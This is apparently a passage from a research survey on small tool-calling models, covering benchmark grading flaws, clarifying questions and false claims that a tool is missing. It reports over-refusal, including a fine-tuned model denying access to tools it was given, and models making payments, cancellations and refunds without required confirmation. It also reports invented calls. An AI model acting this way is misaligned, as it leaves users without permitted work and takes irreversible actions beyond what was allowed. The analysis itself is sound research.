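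The audit found that the grader had passed 26 of the 200 conversations (13%) even though the model did not give the required response on the right turn. xLAM-2-8B declined on the right turn in 5 of 48 withheld-function conversations (10.4%), close to its overall GAR of 10%.

The best-known figure from the audit is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues report that in 92.3% of 78 audited cases in which xLAM missed the required decline, it called the withheld function, as in the Tesla example. There are several problems with this:

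- The appendix lists only 48 withheld-function conversations for xLAM, so the other 30 seem to come from other models. In seven of the 78, the model did decline on the right turn.
- The label behind the figure reads "held-out tool fired late", and the appendix places the call at the "synthetic-injection turn". If that is the turn on which the program restores the function, the call was correct.
- In a separate experiment, a detector looked for calls to missing functions and calls with invented arguments on the altered turn. It found one in 43% of xLAM-2-8B's withheld-function conversations. Even if all of those were misses, they would make up less than half of the 180 conversations without a decline.

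The audit may have oversampled conversations with needless calls, which would explain part of the difference. Still, 92.3% can't be the general rate at which xLAM-2-8B invents the missing tool. Other models seem to do it rarely. Across the seven models in *Asking Earns Nothing*, 5 of 343 attempts to change something on a withheld-function turn used the missing function's name. The rest used listed functions, sometimes as a legitimate workaround, such as copying a file and deleting the original when the move function was withheld.

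### An empty list and the wording rule

GAR depends on a program that labels each reply. A reply with a valid call counts as a call. Otherwise, the program searches the text for phrases typical of declining, asking or confirming. A reply with none of these phrases gets the label "other", which GAR ignores.

An empty list, `[]`, contains neither a call nor text, so it should count as "other" under these rules. Hammer's original training and prompt made `[]` the standard output when no tool fits. A Hammer model that returned `[]` on every altered turn would score 0% for declining and 0% for asking, the same as a model that made a harmful call every time. Hammer 2.1's "non-function call response" could still be an empty list. If a developer adds the `respond` function from MadeAgents' sample code, a polite refusal sent through it would count as a call. BFCL uses its own tool lists, so `respond`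 probably didn't affect these results.

Hammer-2.1-7B appears more restrained in the detector's results than in its scores. On the altered turn, it called a missing function or invented an argument in only 18% of withheld-function conversations, the lowest rate of the six models tested. Qwen3-8B did so in 26.5%, although it declined far more often. When details were missing, Hammer's rate was 42.5%, so its 0.5% score for asking reflects a good deal of guessing.

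The score of zero is still fair, since users get no explanation from an empty list. But the score doesn't mean that Hammer called a useless tool every time.

The wording rule has the opposite weakness for talkative models. It counted Qwen3-8B as asking in 534 of the 800 conversations, but only 168 of those were missing a detail. At most 200 of the others had a withheld function, so the rule also counted a question in at least 166 of the 400 unaltered conversations. A closing line such as "Would you like me to do anything else?" may be enough to count as asking.

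GAR also accepts the required response at any turn, so a model that guesses a ticker symbol, buys the wrong shares and asks a question three turns later gets full credit. Zhao and colleagues therefore recounted seven models using only the altered turn. Qwen3-8B's rate of asking fell from 84% to 66%, ToolACE-2-8B's fell from 39% to 32.5%, and xLAM-2-8B's rate of declining fell from 10% to 4.5%. The wide gaps between families remained, but differences of about ten points deserve little weight.

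The second benchmark, τ²-bench, provides limited evidence. It uses a language model to simulate airline and shop customers, who can answer questions. xLAM-2-8B asked a question in all 36 tasks that required one, and Hammer-2.1-7B did so in 6. However, neither model changed a database in either domain, and their overall scores were identical. In a different run with another simulated customer, xLAM-2-8B scored 29.8% on the shop tasks instead of 5.3%. The first run's results may reflect how the models connected to the benchmark more than their judgement.

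### Prompting again after a missed call

Zhao and colleagues also tried to change the models' choices without further training. Their first method targets missed calls. When a model ends a turn with a reply that contains no call, a program deletes the reply and lists what the tools have done so far. It then tells the model to make one more call if any part of the request is unfinished, and otherwise to answer normally. The program does this at most once per turn.

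On unaltered conversations of normal length, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 48.5% to 60%, while ToolACE-2-8B's fell from 50% to 29%. xLAM-2-8B gained three points and Hammer-2.1-7B 1.5. The program can't distinguish an early stop from a finished task, so it prompts the model in both cases. Qwen3-8B had often stopped too soon, and the prompt made it continue. ToolACE-2-8B tended to respond with another call that damaged a correct result. GPT-5.4 received the prompt at the end of every turn, and its accuracy barely changed.

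For Qwen3-8B, deleting the earlier reply was the important step. The full method raised its accuracy over all four sets by 7 points, but a version that left the reply in place lowered it by 0.9 points. Perhaps a model tends to repeat its statement that the work is done if that statement is still in the context. Leaving out the list of tool results changed accuracy by less than a point.

The same push toward calling tools hurts when the model should wait. On the missing-detail set, Qwen3-8B's rate of asking for the detail fell by 7 points. xLAM-2-8B gained on both unaltered sets but lost 2.9 points across all four, so its losses on the altered sets must have outweighed its gains.

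### Retracting an unwarranted call

The second method uses the detector for missing functions and invented arguments. In one version, the program retracts the first suspicious call in a conversation and asks the model to reply again without calling a tool. In the other, it acts only on the altered turn, where it replaces the call with a fixed sentence saying that the required capability or information is not available. These are the results when a function was withheld:

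| Model | Declined before | Declined after retry | Change in accuracy: retry | Change in accuracy: fixed reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0% | 63.5% | −11.5 points | +7.0 points |
| xLAM-2-8B | 10.0% | 18.0% | −6.5 points | +8.5 points |
| Hammer-2.1-7B | 0.0% | 0.5% | −24.0 points | 0.0 points |
| ToolACE-2-8B | 12.5% | 48.5% | −15.5 points | +6.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.5% | 89.0% | −11.0 points | +4.5 points |

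Retrying made most models decline more often and finish fewer tasks, mainly because many retries came on the wrong turn. For the open models, only 11% to 49% of retries fell on the altered turn. In the rest, the model was told not to call a tool when it needed one. These misplaced retries occurred in 262 of the 302 conversations that passed without retrying but failed with it. The detector compared each call with the tool list from the start of the conversation, so it could flag a correct call to a function that the program had since restored. Checking against the current list would remove that error.

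ToolACE-2-8B's rise from 12.5% to 48.5% therefore overstates its improvement. In 43 of the 74 conversations where the model newly declined, it declined only on a turn that required a call. GAR counted these false refusals as successes because its scoring doesn't depend on when a refusal occurs.

Hammer-2.1-7B's accuracy fell from 27.5% to 3.5%, yet it gave a recognisable refusal in only one of the 200 conversations. The retries evidently stopped many calls that it needed to make. Returning an empty list instead of those calls would produce this result.

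The fixed reply improved accuracy or left it unchanged for every model on both altered sets. The largest gain was 13 points, for ToolACE-2-8B on missing details. The reply prevented calls that would have left the services in the wrong state, and its wording didn't affect the score because the grader skips that turn. But the program used the benchmark's labels to choose which turn to act on, and a deployed assistant has no such labels. The retries didn't use them, so the experiment can't show that a fixed reply works better than a second attempt. That would require running both on the same turns.

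## Vague requests: training models to ask before calling

*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells a trading assistant to add a company's stock to a watchlist but doesn't name the company. One model assumes Apple, looks up the ticker symbol and adds AAPL. When the user explains that the company is Zeta Corp, the model adds ZETA but leaves AAPL on the list. A model trained with the paper's method, TRUST, asks for the company's name first and adds only ZETA.

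### Three kinds of vagueness

The watchlist request lacks a required value, and so does "Set an alarm to wake me up", which gives no time. This kind of vagueness is the easiest to detect because the tool definition lists the required values. If the model leaves one blank, ordinary software can find the gap.

A second kind of vague request contains a reference with several possible meanings. Suppose a user says "Text Anna that I'm running late" and has two contacts called Anna. The call has a recipient and a message, so checking it against the tool's definition reveals nothing wrong. The model has to check the contact list to see that the name fits two people. In the EffectWorld experiments, models never learned to ask about ambiguous contacts.

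The third kind is a request that fits two or more similar tools. In an example from *Disambiguation-Centric Finetuning Makes Enterprise Tool-Calling LLMs More Realistic and Less Risky* (Hathidara, Yu and Schreiber, 2025), a logistics manager wants help to "manage and monitor our logistics tasks". The assistant asks whether that means tracking orders, managing warehouse resources or monitoring transport records. It asks for missing values later, once it knows which job the user wants done.

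To find out how common such problems are, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Ask*, had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for 100 tools. Of the flawed requests, 56% lacked a required detail and 11% had several possible meanings. The rest contained wrong information or asked for something the tools couldn't do. The study has no category for similar tools, probably because each volunteer wrote with one tool in mind. At the software company SAP, where Hathidara and colleagues work, 35% to 38% of requests to a production assistant bring up near-duplicate tools.

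### When a default is better than a question

Some vague requests have an obvious reading. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about today's stock performance without naming a company. A model that assumes the user means the S&P 500, the most widely followed US index, will often be right.

Let p be the probability that the default is what the user wants, L the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and q the cost of a question. Asking is better when

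(1 − p) × L > q

If the assistant reports the wrong index, the user can correct it with one message, which takes about as much effort as answering a question. L and q are therefore roughly equal, so guessing is better. For a share purchase, L might be a thousand times q, so the model should ask unless p is above 99.9%. A wrong watchlist entry is easy to delete, but with thousands of listed companies to choose from, p is close to zero, so asking is still better.

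This assumes that the user notices a wrong guess. Users are much more likely to notice if the reply includes an explanation such as "Here is the S&P 500, since you didn't name a company" than if it gives only a number.

### Why models fill the gap

Wang and colleagues attribute invented arguments to next-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Once the model has written

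```
{"name": "set_alarm", "arguments": {"time": "
```

the likeliest continuation is a time, whether or not the user gave one. To ask a question instead, the model would have to choose a different first word, before it starts the call.

The explanation is plausible, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it. Shi and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B already called tools too readily before instruction tuning, which is consistent with the explanation. However, supervised fine-tuning also trains a model to predict the next token, and it can teach a model to ask. The examples therefore seem to matter more than the objective, because a model that has mostly seen complete calls will produce one.

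Their remedy, Ask-when-Needed, is a prompt that has the model compare the request with the tool definitions before every call. The model asks a question if a detail is missing or looks wrong, and tells the user if the tools can't do the job. It makes a call only when none of these problems applies. Wang and colleagues tested the prompt on 200 requests they had altered by hand. GPT-4o asked the expected question on 90% of requests with a missing detail, up from 52%, and on 80% of those with several possible meanings, up from 18%. Correct calls rose less, from 48% to 58% for requests with a missing detail and from 28% to 46% for those with several possible meanings.

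They tested commercial models and two very large DeepSeek models, so these gains may not carry over to a model small enough to run on a phone. When Shi and colleagues added a similar instruction to Qwen3.5-4B's prompt, it asked twice as often but missed many more of the calls it should have made.

### The 599 under-specified requests in FAIL-TaLMs

Treviño and colleagues built FAIL-TaLMs, a benchmark with 906 working tools, from 575 complete requests. They removed details by hand to make 599 under-specified versions. For example, "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" became "What is the weather?" They asked each model whether it had enough information, and counted "no" and "I don't know" as noticing that details were missing. In a separate run, the model could also ask a person questions.

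| Model | Solved, complete requests | Solved, under-specified | Noticed the gap | Solved, under-specified, with a person to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 28% | 14% | 2% | 24% |
| Llama 405B | 53% | 25% | 11% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 36% | 18% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 31% | 42% | 61% |

Llama 8B detected almost none of the gaps, even though the question included a hint that something might be missing. Larger versions did better but still missed most of them. The 70-billion-parameter version detected 19% and the 405-billion-parameter version 11%.

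The yes-or-no question probably understates what the models can do. When they had a person to ask, they asked on 21% to 61% of the under-specified requests, and Llama 8B recovered most of the accuracy it had lost. A small model may therefore ask a useful question during a task even after answering at the start that it had everything it needed.

Wrong guesses can inflate the success rates without help. GPT-4o judged whether each answer solved the request, but it was shown only the shortened request, without the city or company that had been removed, so a forecast for the wrong city could pass. Nearly all of Llama 8B's successes came on requests that it had classified as missing nothing.

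### Incomplete requests to phone assistants

*HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studies a setting closer to everyday use, with 1,063 tools based on the functions of popular apps. It comes from OPPO, the phone maker behind the Hammer models. In OPPO's anonymised user logs, 76% of requests had fewer than ten tokens, so missing details are to be expected.

In HammerBench, the model writes a partial call that contains only what the user has said so far, and the benchmark compares it with a correct partial call. The model doesn't have to ask for the missing details. The first two columns below give accuracy on single requests. The last two show how often the model included a parameter that didn't belong in the call, in conversations where the user supplies details one at a time.

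| Model | Complete request | Incomplete request | Wrong parameter, first turn | Wrong parameter, last turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8% | 58.1% | 24.7% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0% | 51.1% | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 78.0% | 32.2% | 52.5% | 18.1% |
| xLAM-7B | 73.5% | 48.8% | 47.2% | 18.1% |
| ToolACE-8B | 78.8% | 51.9% | 29.6% | 25.5% |
| Hammer-2.1-7B | 68.9% | 59.3% | 19.1% | 13.3% |
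| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 78.8% | 8.5% | 6.6% |

Five of the six small models match GPT-4o or come within six points of it when requests are complete, but all six fall at least 19 points behind it when requests are incomplete. Ministral 8B added a wrong parameter to more than half of its first calls, when it had the least information, and to fewer than a fifth of its last ones.

Hammer-2.1-7B lost the least accuracy of the small models. It can often leave a value blank when it should, but in BFCL's multi-turn conversations it asked the user for a missing detail only 0.5% of the time.

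A program can use that ability. After each turn, it compares the model's partial call with the tool definition and triggers a question about any required values that are still missing. HammerBench fine-tuned one version of Qwen2.5-7B to work this way and another to write its own questions. In 100 conversations of an unfamiliar kind, the version with partial calls completed 84% of the tasks and the other completed 68%. With so few conversations, the true gap could be as small as about four points. The method also covers only the first kind of vagueness, because a call to the wrong Anna has all its required values and so triggers no question.

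### AskToAct: making dialogues from complete requests

To train a model to ask, a developer needs vague requests for which the missing answers are known. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ASKTOACT*, obtained them by working backwards from an existing tool-calling dataset:

1. They took a complete request and its correct calls, and chose which parameters to hide: none, one, several from the same call, or several from different calls.
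2. GPT-4 rewrote the request, either deleting each chosen value or replacing it with something vaguer. A request that mentions fried chicken and Lyft might become "Order me some food and book a ride home."
3. A filter removed rewrites whose new wording was still too close to the original value. This left 3,684 requests.
4. GPT-4 wrote a question for each hidden value. A template supplied the user's answer, the assistant confirmed it, and the dialogue ended with the original calls.
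5. They inserted a mistake into 1,565 dialogues, such as asking for something the user had already said, followed by a correction. The training loss skips the mistake, so the model learns to correct it without learning to make it.

They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about ten elevenths of the daily-life requests and kept the rest for testing. Two other sets of tools, for machine-learning models and multimedia, appeared only in the test. A language model played the user. The results below come from the hardest version, in which it took on six personalities. Efficiency is the share of question rounds that recover a missing value. The parameter score is an F1 score for the values in the final calls.

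| Model | Missing values recovered | Efficiency | Parameter score | Recovered, new tools | Parameter score, new tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untuned | 69.1% | 18.4% | 1.8 | 57.9% | 3.2 |
| AskToAct 7B | 79.5% | 68.5% | 73.4 | 66.9% | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 76.4% | 49.9% | 69.8 | 59.0% | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 65.9% | 76.7 | 61.3% | 66.0 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that AskToAct recovers over 79% of unspecified intents. It does so on all three versions of the daily-life test, but the untuned model already recovered 69% to 80%. The untuned model asked many questions, most of them useless, and then usually failed to write a correct call. On the new tools, it needed about five rounds per request, compared with 1.9 after training. Training therefore mainly made the questions more efficient and the calls more accurate.

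Even that gain depends on the old starting model. Without any of this training, Qwen2.5-7B came within four points of AskToAct's parameter score on daily-life requests and scored five points higher than AskToAct on the new tools. A developer who starts with a recent model should expect a smaller improvement from the same data.

### Training on near-duplicate business tools

Hathidara and colleagues designed their method, DiaFORGE, for companies with thousands of overlapping tools. It builds each training dialogue around one correct tool:

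1. The program picks the tool, a fitting type of employee and a goal for that employee.
2. It finds the five tools whose names, descriptions and parameters are most similar to the correct one, and offers all six to the assistant.
3. A language model makes up realistic values for the required parameters, such as an ID number or a date.
4. A second model plays the employee. It opens with a request that could fit several of the tools, and gives more detail only when the assistant asks. Once the assistant has found the right tool, it asks for the missing values and makes the call.
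5. Rule-based checks and further language models reject any dialogue with a wrong call, a missing value or an incoherent turn.

Each assistant turn then becomes a training example. The prompt is the conversation up to that point, and the target text is the assistant's private reasoning and its reply. Hathidara and colleagues got 13,649 examples from 5,000 dialogues and used them to fine-tune six models with LoRA.

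The test used 119 business tools that were not in the training data and a simulated employee who answered the model's questions. A conversation counts as correct if the model's first call names the right tool and has exactly the right arguments.

| Model | Correct | Wrong or extra calls | No call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, with an optimised prompt | 24% | 14% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned | 81% | 9% | 5% |
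| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 80% | 8% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, with an optimised prompt | 62% | 2% | 36% |

Both small models ended well ahead of GPT-4o on correct calls, though GPT-4o made fewer wrong ones. Most of Gemma's improvement came from conversations that had previously ended without a call. Its wrong or extra calls fell by only five points, or about six conversations. Fine-tuning may have taught Gemma to finish conversations with a call more than it taught it to tell similar tools apart.

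An experiment with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma gives better evidence that the near-duplicates matter. When Hathidara and colleagues left them out of the training data, accuracy fell from 89% to 63%, and wrong or extra calls rose from 3% to 18%. They didn't repeat the experiment with the smaller models.

In every training dialogue, one of the listed tools can fulfill the request, so the model never sees a vague request that no listed tool can fulfill. Hathidara and colleagues plan to add such cases in later work.

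### TRUST: a reward based on uncertainty

AskToAct and DiaFORGE teach a model to imitate good dialogues. TRUST instead uses reinforcement learning on the model's own replies. Zhou and colleagues were concerned that this makes a model confident in its mistakes. They measured confidence by perplexity, which is low when the model finds its own words likely:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

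Before training, Qwen3-4B's correct decisions mostly had lower perplexity than its wrong ones, and the two distributions overlapped by 34.5%. After ordinary reinforcement learning on the When2Call training set, the overlap rose to 70.2%, so a developer could no longer use high perplexity as a sign that the model should stop and ask.

TRUST adds a certainty factor c to the reward:

m = average perplexity of wrong replies − average perplexity of correct replies

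c = σ(m / 0.1)

reward = format score + answer score + c × decision score

The decision score is 3 for the right type of reply, 2 for a near miss, and 1 for any other choice. A near miss means asking instead of declining, calling instead of answering directly, or the reverse of either. If wrong replies have an average perplexity of 1.3 and correct ones 1.1, then m is 0.2 and c is about 0.88. Multiplying the decision score by c gives 2.64 for the right decision and 0.88 for a clearly wrong one. If the two perplexities are swapped, c falls to 0.12, and the results are 0.36 and 0.12.

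Zhou and colleagues describe c as pushing wrong decisions towards higher perplexity. But in the published formula, c is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it changes only how much the decision counts relative to the format and the answer. The decision counts least when the model is confidently wrong, which is when a correction would seem most useful. The method did reduce the overlap to 35.3%, but the reason isn't obvious from the formula.

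The results cover a 4B model and an 8B model. In the table, "plain" means ordinary reinforcement learning for the 4B model and a checklist-based reward for the 8B model. ToolSandbox is a conversational test of tool use.

| Model | When2Call accuracy | Called a tool with none listed | BFCL, detail missing: passed | ToolSandbox overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 69.4% | 41.5% | 35.0% | 52.9 |
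| Qwen3-4B, plain | 72.5% | 5.7% | 25.0% | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, TRUST | 80.8% | 17.8% | 45.5% | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, plain | 43.8% | 75.4% | 18.0% | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, TRUST | 62.3% | 49.9% | 28.0% | 68.3 |

TRUST beat plain training at both model sizes on nearly every measure. The exception was that the 4B model called a tool when none was listed about three times as often after TRUST as after plain training. The 8B model's lower When2Call scores are weak evidence of an effect of size, because it started from a version without instruction tuning and learned from long conversations instead of When2Call's own training questions.

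The ten-point gains on BFCL's missing-detail conversations are the most relevant to the watchlist problem, although BFCL's grader gives no credit for asking the question. In conversations with nothing missing, TRUST slightly lowered the 4B model's score, from 63.5% to 60.5%.

### The cost of needless questions

Plain reinforcement learning cut the 4B model's success in those complete conversations from 63.5% to 31%. On ToolSandbox, the same model had the lowest overall score of the three 4B versions, but it would have ranked first in a test of only vague requests because it scored highest when information was insufficient (96.0). Zhou and colleagues conclude that it had become too cautious.

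A detail is missing only if the user hasn't given it and none of the model's tools can look it up. One of their cases shows how asking for other details can lead to further errors. A user planning a drive named two cities, and the comparison model asked for their postal codes although it had a tool to look them up. It then lost track of the task and never added the 30 gallons of fuel the user wanted.

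Training data can encourage unnecessary questions. Only about 8% of AskToAct's requests are complete, so the model gets few examples where it should ask nothing. In a test on 100 requests, 9% of the trained model's turns still asked for something the user had clearly stated, down from 25% before training. Adding corrections to the training dialogues reduced the share of missing values that the model never clarified from 34% to 27%, but it raised irrelevant questions from 8% to 12% of turns and imprecise ones from 7% to 15%.

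Needless questions matter more when vague requests are rare. The percentages in *Learning to Ask* are consistent with 150 flawed requests out of 1,000, or 15%. Suppose a model asks a question on 80% of vague requests and 10% of clear ones. If 15% of requests are vague, about two in five of its questions are needless. At SAP, by contrast, 76% to 81% of calls to tools with required parameters are missing at least one. If 80% of requests were vague, only 3% of the same model's questions would be needless.

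The volunteers had the tool descriptions in front of them, so the rate for ordinary users is probably higher than 15%. A developer should still measure it in real traffic before deciding how readily a model should ask for clarification. Both the training data and the test should also include complete requests.

### Simulated users and real ones

In most of these experiments, a program simulates an unusually helpful user. DiaFORGE's simulated employee knows the correct tool and has every ID number ready. In *Learning to Ask*, the program gives a prepared answer whenever the model's question is similar enough to the expected one. A real employee might not know what a "Node ID" is, and might give up after the second question.

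DiaFORGE's training and test dialogues also come from the same simulator, so a model can learn how this particular user behaves. The fine-tuned Gemma 4B's accuracy was 81% with a responsive user and 53% with a fixed script. Part of that drop comes from the script itself, which can't answer questions its writer didn't expect. Hathidara and colleagues also had four language models play the employee, and the accuracy of their 49-billion-parameter model stayed between 86% and 89%. The result doesn't depend on which model plays the employee, but all four had the same information to give.

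Models do worse when users answer less cooperatively. HammerBench includes conversations in which the assistant asks for several details and the user supplies only one. In these conversations, the average share of turns completed before the first error was 44% for Qwen2.5-7B, down from 53% when the user answered everything. It fell from 46% to 26% for ToolACE-8B and from 73% to 69% for GPT-4o. When users answered with a reference to personal information instead of the value itself, Hammer-2.1-7B's score fell from 61% to 46%.

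Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users may not reproduce real users' partial or inconsistent answers, or their limited patience. There is little evidence from real people. In *Learning to Ask*, five volunteers rated the relevance and helpfulness of the questions at 4.2 out of 5, but they had written the requests themselves with the tool descriptions available. A trial with ordinary users would also need to count how many abandon the task when the assistant asks a question.

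## False reports that a tool is missing

A user planning a trip to Tokyo next month asks an assistant for the average high and low temperatures, their mean, and the result in Fahrenheit. The assistant is Granite-4.0-350M, an IBM model with 350 million parameters, and it has two functions, `get_weather(city)` and `calculate(expression)`. It calls neither. It apologises, says it has no access to real-time weather data, and offers to do the arithmetic if the user supplies the temperatures. *TOUMAII* (Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a complete failure to use an available tool.

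The case is slightly less clear than that, because `get_weather` takes no date and may not cover next month. But the model replied that it had no weather data at all, without mentioning this problem, so the user wouldn't learn that the assistant can look up Tokyo's weather.

TOUMAII is a collection of about 4.5 million preference pairs. The better reply in each pair comes from an existing set of tool-calling conversations, and one of six small models wrote the worse reply at the same point in the conversation. Up to 75% of the worse replies from Granite-4.0-350M contained no readable call, depending on the source of the conversations. The larger models more often called the right function with wrong arguments.

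A model that makes no valid tool call may have denied having the tool, but it may also have asked a question, answered from memory or garbled the call. Most tests count only the missing call. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) gave models 750 professional questions that required a tool. Qwen2.5-7B made no valid call on 28.5% of them, and Llama 3.1 8B made none on 20.6%. Llama also called a tool on 98.4% of the 250 questions that needed none, so a general tendency not to call tools can't explain its omissions. In *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026), leaving out a required tool accounted for 52% to 87% of the tool-selection errors of five small models. None of these figures shows how often a model told the user that it had no tool.

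### A fine-tuned model that denied having its tools

*Small agents should know what their tools do*, by Kovalenko and Redchych, counts false reports that a tool is missing. Kovalenko and Redchych built EffectWorld, a simulated office in which a model uses 18 functions to manage contacts, a calendar, email and tasks. A program generates each task with a correct solution, runs the model's calls and checks the result. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B with LoRA on 2,988 solved office tasks and on 15,001 conversations from three public collections: NVIDIA's Nemotron-Agentic, Nous Research's Hermes function-calling data, and ToolACE. They recorded each office task twice, once with one call per turn and once with several.

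The model's success rate rose from 52.6% to 99.4% on new office tasks of the same kinds. It also rose from 51.7% to 81.2% on a harder set with unfamiliar kinds of task and distracting tools, and from 74.4% to 79.0% in a simulated online shop whose functions the model had never seen. But its call accuracy on single-turn BFCL requests fell from 88.0% to 31.4% on those written by the benchmark's developers (the non-live part) and from 76.2% to 58.2% on those contributed by users (the live part).

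The table shows how many BFCL requests the model answered without any call. The last two columns are for retrained versions, described below.

| BFCL requests | Total | Before training | Unfiltered data | Filtered data | Filtered data with near-miss declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need a call: simple Python | 400 | 0 | 374 | 0 | 0 |
| Need a call: choice of functions | 200 | 2 | 186 | 2 | 1 |
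| Need a call: one function, several times | 200 | 0 | 103 | 0 | 0 |
| Need a call: live, one function | 258 | 10 | 89 | 4 | 7 |
| Need a call: live, choice of functions | 1,053 | 21 | 201 | 25 | 12 |
| No suitable tool | 240 | 213 | 230 | 180 | 215 |
| No suitable tool: live | 884 | 713 | 773 | 656 | 685 |

The model failed on 374 of the 400 simple Python requests. In 255 of those failures, almost 64% of all the requests, it falsely reported that it didn't have access to the tool it had just been given. In most of the other failures, it worked out the answer in words.

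Several other scores did not reveal the problem. Irrelevance detection rose from 88.8% to 95.8%, since any refusal passes that test. The multi-turn score rose from 21.9% to 26.0%. Even on BFCL's 16-item relevance test, passes fell only from 14 to 10, which could be chance.

### The refusal phrases in the public data

Kovalenko and Redchych traced the denials to the public conversations. About 780 of those from Nemotron, less than 4% of the training set, contained phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that...", and in some the refusal also appeared in the user's message. Other examples also encouraged the model to reply without calling a tool. About 16% of the whole set began with a reply that made no call, and one kind of office task included an arithmetic question that the assistant answered in prose.

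They attribute this to the model merging these examples into a stock refusal for anything that looks like a request for a calculation. They compare it to chat models that refuse harmless questions worded like dangerous ones. In BFCL, when one function was available, the model made no call on 94% of the developers' Python requests and 34% of the live requests from users. The explanation would account for this difference if the developers' requests contain more calculations.

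Many of the original refusals may have been correct, but Kovalenko and Redchych don't report how many were. Whether "I don't have access to a tool for that" is true depends on which tools are listed, and a small model can learn to produce the sentence without learning to check the list.

The office tests couldn't reveal the habit because every office task either needed a call or was plainly unrelated to the tools.

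To repair the data, they removed 1,751 public conversations that contained refusal phrases, capped examples that open without a tool call at 5% of each public source, and deleted the arithmetic question. They then added other conversations to keep the total almost the same and trained again from the original Qwen3-4B.

Non-live call accuracy recovered to 84.8%, and the model called a function on all 400 simple Python requests. Most of the remaining 3.2-point gap is unrelated to refusing and comes from Java and JavaScript calls and from requests that need several different functions. The three changes were made at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the refusal phrases from that of the other examples without calls. Each version was also trained only once, but random variation between runs is unlikely to produce a swing of more than 50 points.

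### What the filter removed along with the refusals

The filtered model called tools that were no use for the request more often than the original model did. Its irrelevance detection fell from 88.8% before any training to 75.0%, and from 81.1% to 74.4% on live requests. The filter matched on wording, so it deleted justified declines along with unjustified ones, and every public conversation that remained contained a call.

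The new errors were mostly calls to tools on the right topic. The model called a function that computes the internal rate of return when asked for an external rate, and a mortgage calculator when asked about compound interest. When asked for a lion's dominant genetic trait, it called a function that looks up how common a genetic variant is and gave "Lion" as the variant's identifier. The three models in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* made the same kind of error on only 6 to 17 of the 240 irrelevance items, compared with 60 for the filtered model. Fine-tuning on tool calls therefore doesn't have to do this much damage.

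Kovalenko and Redchych first tried to restore the model's tendency to decline by training it on office tasks. In 299 of the 2,987 training tasks, they removed the function that the request needed and made the correct reply a short statement of what was missing. The model still declined 180 of BFCL's 240 non-live irrelevance items, but it declined only 586 of the 884 live ones, down from 656.

The examples did change the model's behaviour elsewhere. When a user asked the model to reply to someone who had never written, the filtered model handled only 19% of the tasks correctly and usually emailed somebody anyway. With the added declines, it handled 58% correctly.

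Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that models learn the cue in an example rather than the general lesson. In the office declines, the cue was an absent function. BFCL's irrelevance items always offer a function, often one with a name that seems to fit the request, and the model has to recognize that it does something else. Learning to decline when a function was absent didn't teach the model to decline on these items.

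### Near-miss declines

They then built examples with the second cue, which they call near-miss declines:

1. Take a public request that originally led to a call, and remove all its tools.
2. Offer one to three tools from other conversations that are close in topic, judged by the words in their names and descriptions. Leave out any that nearly duplicate the tool that was called.
3. Give the result to the original Qwen3-4B. If it declines, keep the example and use its reply as the correct one.

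The third step lowers the risk that another tool could still serve the request. Hammer's method, which deletes the correct tool, does not address this risk. The original model declined 3,831 of 6,000 candidates, and 1,500 of these replaced other public conversations in the filtered set.

The retrained model declined 215 of the 240 irrelevance items, two more than the original. It also didn't go back to refusing requests it could serve. On live requests with a choice of functions, it failed to call one in 12 of 1,053 cases, compared with 25 for the filtered model and 21 for the original. Near-miss declines therefore improved decisions about both when to call a function and when to decline, which few of the remedies in earlier sections did.

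The retrained model averaged 70.0 on the four main BFCL scores, compared with 65.7 for the filtered model and 68.7 for the original. Its lead over the original comes mainly from multi-turn conversations and live calls, and shrinks to 78.6 against 78.4 when Kovalenko and Redchych average nine BFCL scores instead of four. On live irrelevance items, the retrained model still scored 3.5 points below the original.

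The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the cue. The training data contained about two and a half times as many near-miss declines as office declines. The near-miss declines also covered a far wider range of tools, and their wording came from the original model, which was already good at declining. Training a model on its own earlier replies may restore its earlier behaviour whatever the cue is. A stricter test would use equal numbers of both kinds from the same source. Hammer's results are compatible with the cue explanation, since the related tools left in many of its examples would have supplied the near-miss cue.

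Near-miss declines had the serious side effect of making the model skip required confirmations more often. The system prompt told the model to get the user's confirmation before doing anything irreversible. In the online shop, the number of payments, cancellations and refunds without confirmation rose from 24 to 64 over 547 tasks, and success fell from 82.6% to 73.9%. The original model had made 7 such calls. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the contrast between calling a tool that fits and declining when it doesn't made the model less likely to ask for confirmation before a call.

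### Training against bad refusals

Another way to stop false refusals is to show the model examples of them and train it not to write them. Kovalenko and Redchych made 996 usable pairs in which the better reply was the correct call and the worse one was a stock refusal, and added 6,580 pairs covering 17 other kinds of mistake. They continued training the filtered model for 300 steps with each of three methods. One was direct preference optimisation. Another, unlikelihood training, penalises the model for finding the bad reply probable:

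loss = −average of log(1 − p)

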